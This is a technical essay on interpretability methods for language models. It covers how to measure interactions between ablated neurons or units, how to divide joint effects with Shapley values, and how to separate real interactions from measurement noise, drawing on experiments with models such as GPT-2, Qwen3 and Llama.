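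Restoring original activations finds copies but not dormant backups, because a backup's original activation contributed nothing. This is an advantage when explaining what the model did on the unmodified text. Gong and colleagues' test is better for predicting what the model will do after someone deletes the units, because the backups then matter too.

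## When effects do not add: interactions between units

If one unit has an effect of 0.35 nats and another has an effect of 0.19, it is tempting to say that the pair accounts for 0.54 nats of the prediction. The clipped-sum example shows how wrong this can be, since each unit there had an effect of 0 while the pair had an effect of 1.186. The interaction measures the discrepancy:

interaction of A and B = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

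The interaction between A and B is also the change in A's effect when B is removed. A matters more without B if the interaction is positive, less if it is negative, and equally if it is zero. For a larger set of units, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects.

### Interactions that the loss creates

An interaction between two units in the log-loss doesn't show that the units are related. In the three-unit example, the contributions to the true token's log-odds (1.5, 1.0 and −0.5) add, but every pair still interacts in the loss.

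| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction in loss | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.533 | 0.847 | +0.314 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.299 | 0.186 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.138 | 0.074 | −0.064 | 0 |

The cause is the convexity of the loss, which also made unit 2 look like a backup for unit 1 earlier. Removing unit 1 moves the prediction to a steeper part of the loss curve, so unit 2 matters more. Removing unit 3 moves it to a flatter part, and removing unit 1 then costs 0.234 nats instead of 0.347. With two possible tokens, the interaction is therefore positive for units that push the same way and negative for units that push opposite ways. If the contributions c₁ and c₂ are small and the true token has probability p,

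interaction ≈ c₁c₂p(1 − p)

For units 1 and 2 this gives 0.157, only half the true value, because the curvature increases as the probability falls towards one half.

The rule about signs can fail when there are more than two tokens. Suppose the logits are (2, 0, 0), with the true token first, and two units each lower the logit of a different rival by 2. Removing either unit raises the loss by 0.519 nats. Removing both makes all three tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.859 nats, less than the sum of 1.038. The interaction is −0.179, although both units help the true token. When the second rival's logit rises, some of the probability it gains comes from the first rival, so the true token loses less.

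### Why margins help

If the normalisation scale is fixed and two units act only by adding their vectors to the final residual stream, removing one changes the margin by the same amount whether or not the other is present, so their interaction in the margin is exactly zero. With the scale fixed, a nonzero interaction must therefore come from computation inside the network, before the final residual stream.

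In the example with two rivals, removing one unit lowers the true token's margin over the first rival by 2, removing the other doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 2, so there is no interaction. The log-odds are less reliable because they combine all the rivals through the logarithm of a sum. They fall by 1.434 for each unit alone and by 2 for both, an interaction of −0.868. They separate the two kinds of interaction cleanly only when a single rival matters.

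The final normalisation can still make two units interact in their effect on a margin, because removing one unit rescales the other's contribution. Holding the scale fixed, as in the test for confidence units, shows how much of the interaction comes from this rescaling.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) used a score of this kind to look for interactions between whole MLPs in GPT-2 small. Each prompt described an event that started in one year and ended in a later year of the same century, and the model had to supply the last two digits of the end year. The score was the mean logit of the endings later than the starting year minus the mean logit of the others. Because this is a weighted sum of logits, the softmax could not have produced the interactions. MLP 2, an early one, partly compensated for the removal of MLPs 1 and 3 under both mean ablation and resampling.

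### Two units that are both required

In the clipped sum, either unit was enough by itself. A small change makes both necessary. Suppose each unit again has an activation of 1, but g is now the sum of the two activations minus 1, with a minimum of 0. The true token's log-odds are still −1 + 3g.

| | Either is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing unit 1 | 0 | +1.186 |
| Effect of zeroing unit 2 | 0 | +1.186 |
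| Sum of single effects | 0 | +2.372 |
| Effect of zeroing both | +1.186 | +1.186 |
| Interaction | +1.186 | −1.186 |

When both units are required, zeroing either one brings g to 0, and zeroing the other as well has no further effect. Adding the two single effects therefore counts the same loss twice. The same pattern appears in the log-odds, so the softmax does not cause it. The log-odds fall by 3 whether one unit or both are zeroed, which gives an interaction of 3 − (3 + 3) = −3.

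Sign flipping adds no information here. Flipping one unit lowers the sum minus 1 to −1, but g is already at its minimum of 0, so the effect is again 1.186.

The same three effects can also come from a chain, in which unit 1 activates unit 2 and only unit 2 writes to the logits. Removing unit 1 then also deactivates unit 2. Checking whether removing unit 1 changes unit 2's activation distinguishes the two cases, as it does for copies and backups.

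### Dividing a joint effect fairly

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides a group's joint reward among its members. For hidden units, the calculation is:

1. Put the units in some order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order, and record how much the loss rises at each removal.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the rises for each unit.

If the prediction requires both units, removing the first raises the loss by 1.186 nats and removing the second has no further effect. Each unit is removed first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.593 nats. If either unit is enough, the first removal has no effect and the second raises the loss by 1.186 nats, so each unit's Shapley value is again 0.593 nats.

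In the three-unit example, the Shapley values are 0.429, 0.292 and −0.155. They add up to 0.566, the rise in loss from zeroing all three units together, whereas the effects of zeroing each unit alone add up to 0.485.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that make this division fair. A unit gets zero if it never changes the score, whichever other units are missing. Two units that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values. A unit's values for two scores add up to its value for their sum, so one can add its values for the log-losses of several tokens. No other division of the total has all these properties.

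The Shapley value divides the effect fairly among the units, but it doesn't show how they work together. A value of 0.593 could belong to a unit whose removal does nothing or to one whose removal does all the damage. To find out whether the model would make the same prediction without the unit, the experimenter needs the single and joint effects used to calculate the value. The Shapley value also averages over states that may be far from the one that produced the prediction, because on average half of the other units have already been removed when a given unit is removed.

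### Sampling, and earlier uses of Shapley values

Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 units takes about a million runs, one for every subset, and each additional unit doubles the number. Estimating them from randomly sampled orders takes fewer runs. Each order takes 20 runs and gives one measurement per unit, so 1,000 orders take 20,000 runs. In the two-unit examples, each measurement is either 0 or 1.186 nats, and averaging 1,000 of them gives a standard error of about 0.02 nats.

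Ghorbani and Zou applied sampling to an image classifier, Inception-v3, with 17,216 filters (units that look for the same pattern at every place in an image). They used two shortcuts that each reduced the computation roughly tenfold. They stopped measuring an order once it had removed so many filters that the classifier no longer worked, and they took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters made no difference.

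*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses both shortcuts. However, stopping early is risky for a single token's log-loss because the loss can keep changing after the prediction has failed. In the three-unit example, removing the last unit lowered the loss again.

Neuroscientists use the same calculation to study brain damage, where removing one part at a time has a long history. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) tests it on a network small enough to understand. An evolutionary algorithm produced this 19-neuron network, which played the arcade game Space Invaders.

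One output neuron stood for "no action". Removing this neuron hardly changed the score, but removing only its inhibitory connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Without that connection, a signal from one of the inputs kept the neuron active, and the player stopped acting. Cutting the connection from that input was harmless on its own, and when Fakhar and Hilgetag cut both connections, the score recovered. The interaction was about as large as the damage from cutting the self-connection alone, with the opposite sign. Neurologists have seen the same pattern in animals and patients, in whom a second injury sometimes reverses the harm done by a first.

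Shapley values, estimated from 1,000 random orders, ranked the "no action" neuron as the most important in the network. To find out why, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the interaction between the two connections and then the neurons' activity during play. Their interaction score has the opposite sign from the one used here because it subtracts what each part contributes when the other is missing. It is positive for parts that are both required and negative for parts that can replace each other.

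### Every subset of twelve neurons

A group of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so an experimenter can measure them all. Yavuz did this in his second study to examine a kind of evidence researchers often give for neuron groups.

His example came from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When it instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. This comparison is good evidence that the group mattered, but it doesn't show whether removing a smaller subset of the group would have been enough, or whether several different subsets would have worked.

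Yavuz could not fit the 32-billion-parameter model into his GPU's memory, so he looked for the same shift in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. He wrote 20 questions that combine two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model has to use an intermediate fact, "Simba", called the bridge. The models recalled nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Yavuz kept the questions for which a model got both the separate facts and the combined answer right and gave the answer's first token a logit at least 1 higher than the bridge's.

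For each question, he chose twelve neurons much as he did in his study of capital cities. He then replaced their activations at the last position with those from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counts as flipped when the bridge's logit exceeds the answer's.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
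| Answers flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer, median and range | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
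| Pairs with a strong interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 8 of the 28 cases where the group flipped the answer, a single neuron was enough, much as rescaling one neuron switched "Austin" to "Texas" in the experiment by Arora and colleagues. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The two findings may be compatible, because Yavuz's replacement values favour a particular wrong answer, on questions that these small models only just answer correctly.

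In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Additive effects can produce this result, as can redundancy. If the margin is 2 and four neurons each lower it by 1.2, any two of them flip the answer, so the four form two separate flipping pairs without any interaction. This explanation fits a pattern that Yavuz found after looking at the data. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one.

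Additive effects cannot explain every case, however. If the effects added exactly and all twelve neurons moved the margin in the same direction, two separate subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group moved the margin by more than twice its original value. The median shift was 1.89 times the original margin in Llama and 1.82 times in Gemma, so at least half of the questions were below that threshold. Yet 7 of 11 questions in Llama and 7 of 10 in Gemma had separate flipping subsets. For some questions, the neurons' effects must have overlapped, or some neurons must have moved the margin in the opposite direction from the others.

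The additive fit predicts each subset's effect by adding up its members' single effects and multiplying the sum by one constant, the slope. A slope of 0.78 means that a subset's effect was typically about 78% of that sum. In his first study, the slope was 1.00.

The slopes can be this far below 1 even though few pairs interact strongly, because twelve neurons form 66 pairs and small interactions accumulate. If twelve equal neurons together do 78% of their summed effect, the shortfall averages only 4% of one neuron's effect per pair. Yavuz would have missed interactions of that size. He ran these models in bfloat16, and the noise floor was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A pair counted as strong only if its interaction exceeded both three times that floor and 5% of the group's effect, so with a floor of 0.5 logits, an interaction of 1 logit would not have counted.

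The selection may also have excluded some interacting neurons. Suppose the model switches to "Simba" only if two neurons both receive their new values. Replacing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would rank highly by its measured effect.

Unlike the neurons in the study of capitals, these groups were tied to particular questions. They had nearly the same effects when Yavuz rephrased the question, but on other questions they moved the margin by only 9% to 18% of its original value. Replacing their activations with values from a different combined question still lowered the median margin by 85% to 92%, so the activations don't simply carry the bridge, and part of the flip comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

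The study covers at most 11 questions per model, with one random group for each, and changes activations only at the last position. Its results are not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons. They do show that removing a group of neurons can change the answer even when most of the neurons in the group are unnecessary.

### Interactions in other models

Interactions seem to matter much more in some groups of units than in others. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined ten MLP units chosen for strongly amplifying their inputs in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. At one intervention strength, the sum of the units' individual effects did not predict the effects of new combinations (R² = −0.023). An additive model fitted to other combinations reached an R² of 0.517, and adding a term for each pair of units raised this to 0.888, with most of the improvement coming from one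 pair.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs among the 30 most important neurons of Llama-3.2-3B and the 20 most important of Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between neurons in late layers. The paper concludes that interactions are noisy and do not provide a useful correction, because the total interaction on a prompt correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with what the single effects left unexplained. But with just 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6, so it is still unclear whether interactions could provide a useful correction.

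Measuring interactions between pairs of units may not be enough either. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions between three groups of attention heads. After accounting for every pair of groups, it still found a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 logits with zero ablation. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the reference value, just as the size of a single effect does. Gong and colleagues found that the effects of randomly chosen heads in GPT-2 small were roughly additive, unlike those of the name-completion heads and their backups.

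### Single neurons and groups of a hundred

Mishra argues that single-neuron effects are not worth measuring. He ablated neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, and recorded the change in average log-loss on its reasoning tokens. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024 nats. A sham change the size of a rounding error gave a noise floor of 0.0001 nats, about four times as large.

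Mishra also split the texts in half and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking. For single neurons, the rank correlation was 0.059, which is close to chance. It was 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100.

Mishra then compared the effect of ablating each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of the effects of ablating its neurons one at a time. The sum was negative for every group, so if effects added, ablating any group would lower the loss. Instead, ablating the whole group raised the loss for 45 of the 50 groups. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. He concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel.

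When the sum of the neurons' individual effects and their effect as a group have opposite signs, either the neurons interact or the measurements are wrong. Cancellation between helpful and harmful neurons cannot explain the difference, because if their effects add, they cancel in the group exactly as they do in the sum.

Real interactions are possible, since a group of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and an average interaction of less than a millionth of a nat per pair could reverse a sum of −0.002 nats. But a small measurement bias would give the same pattern. Suppose each of the 100 neurons truly raises the loss by 0.0000025 nats, the effects add perfectly, and an error in the unmodified loss lowers every measured effect by 0.000025 nats. The individual measurements would then sum to −0.00225 nats, while the measured effect of the whole group would be +0.000225 nats.

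| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one neuron | +0.0000025 | −0.0000225 |
| Sum of 100 single effects | +0.00025 | −0.00225 |
| Effect of ablating all 100 | +0.00025 | +0.000225 |

The sum includes the error 100 times, but the group effect includes it once. The measured sum therefore has the wrong sign and is ten times as large as the group effect, even though no neurons interact. This error is a quarter of Mishra's noise floor. An error shared by all the measurements would produce this result, but random errors would make some of the sums positive. There is no direct evidence that a shared error occurred. Repeating the measurements in 32-bit precision, with an unmodified copy in every batch, would help settle whether one did.

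Some of Mishra's other results suggest that single-neuron scores are not pure noise. His gradient scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with measured ablation effects in a sample spread across the ranking. He considered this too low to rely on, but measurements consisting only of rounding error would be unlikely to correlate that well with the scores. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70 nats, while ablating random groups of up to 10% raised it by at most 0.085.

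The averages are also a poor guide to effects on individual tokens. A neuron that raises the loss by 0.3 nats on one token in 10,000, and does nothing on the rest, has an average effect of 0.00003 nats, close to Mishra's median. That average would be too small to distinguish from noise, even though the neuron strongly affected one prediction. Mishra's results are a strong reason not to rank single neurons by small average effects in low precision. They don't show that single neurons are unimportant for a particular token, and the single neurons that flipped answers in Yavuz's study are evidence that some are important.

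### An order for the measurements

Because units can be combined in so many ways, it makes sense to test single units first and larger sets only where they are likely to be informative.

1. **Single units.** Measure the candidates one at a time, and save the logits of the leading tokens as well as the loss. The margins then need no extra runs.
2. **Pairs among the top candidates.** Twenty units form 190 pairs. The twenty should include some units that contribute a lot directly to the logits but have small single effects, because units that can replace each other would otherwise never enter the test.
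3. **All subsets of a small group.** Choose up to twelve units that interact, or that seem to do the same job, and measure every subset. For twelve units this takes 4,096 runs, less than 1% of what it takes to test every hidden unit in Llama 3.1 8B at one position.
4. **Larger groups.** Ablate the remaining units in groups of about 100, and divide a group further only if its effect is clearly above the noise floor.

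For pairs, the experimenter should calculate the interaction from a margin and compare it with the interactions of randomly chosen pairs. The noise floor also has to be higher than for single effects, because an interaction combines four measurements (neither unit removed, each removed alone, and both removed). If their rounding errors are independent and equally large, the interaction's error is twice that of one measurement.

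The subset measurements give the smallest sets that change the prediction, the exact Shapley values, and any interactions among three or more units. To test whether single and pair terms are enough to describe the effects, the experimenter can fit them to half of the subsets and predict the other half. If the errors are no larger than the noise floor, there is no need to look for interactions among three or more units within that group.

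In larger groups, units that help the prediction and units that oppose it can offset each other's effects, so it is best to separate them by the sign of their gradient scores before forming the groups. Repeatedly halving a group of 100 takes about seven rounds to reach a single unit. If the whole group has a clear effect but neither half does, the units responsible may be in both halves and able to replace each other. The experimenter should then report the effect for the group instead of dividing it among its members.
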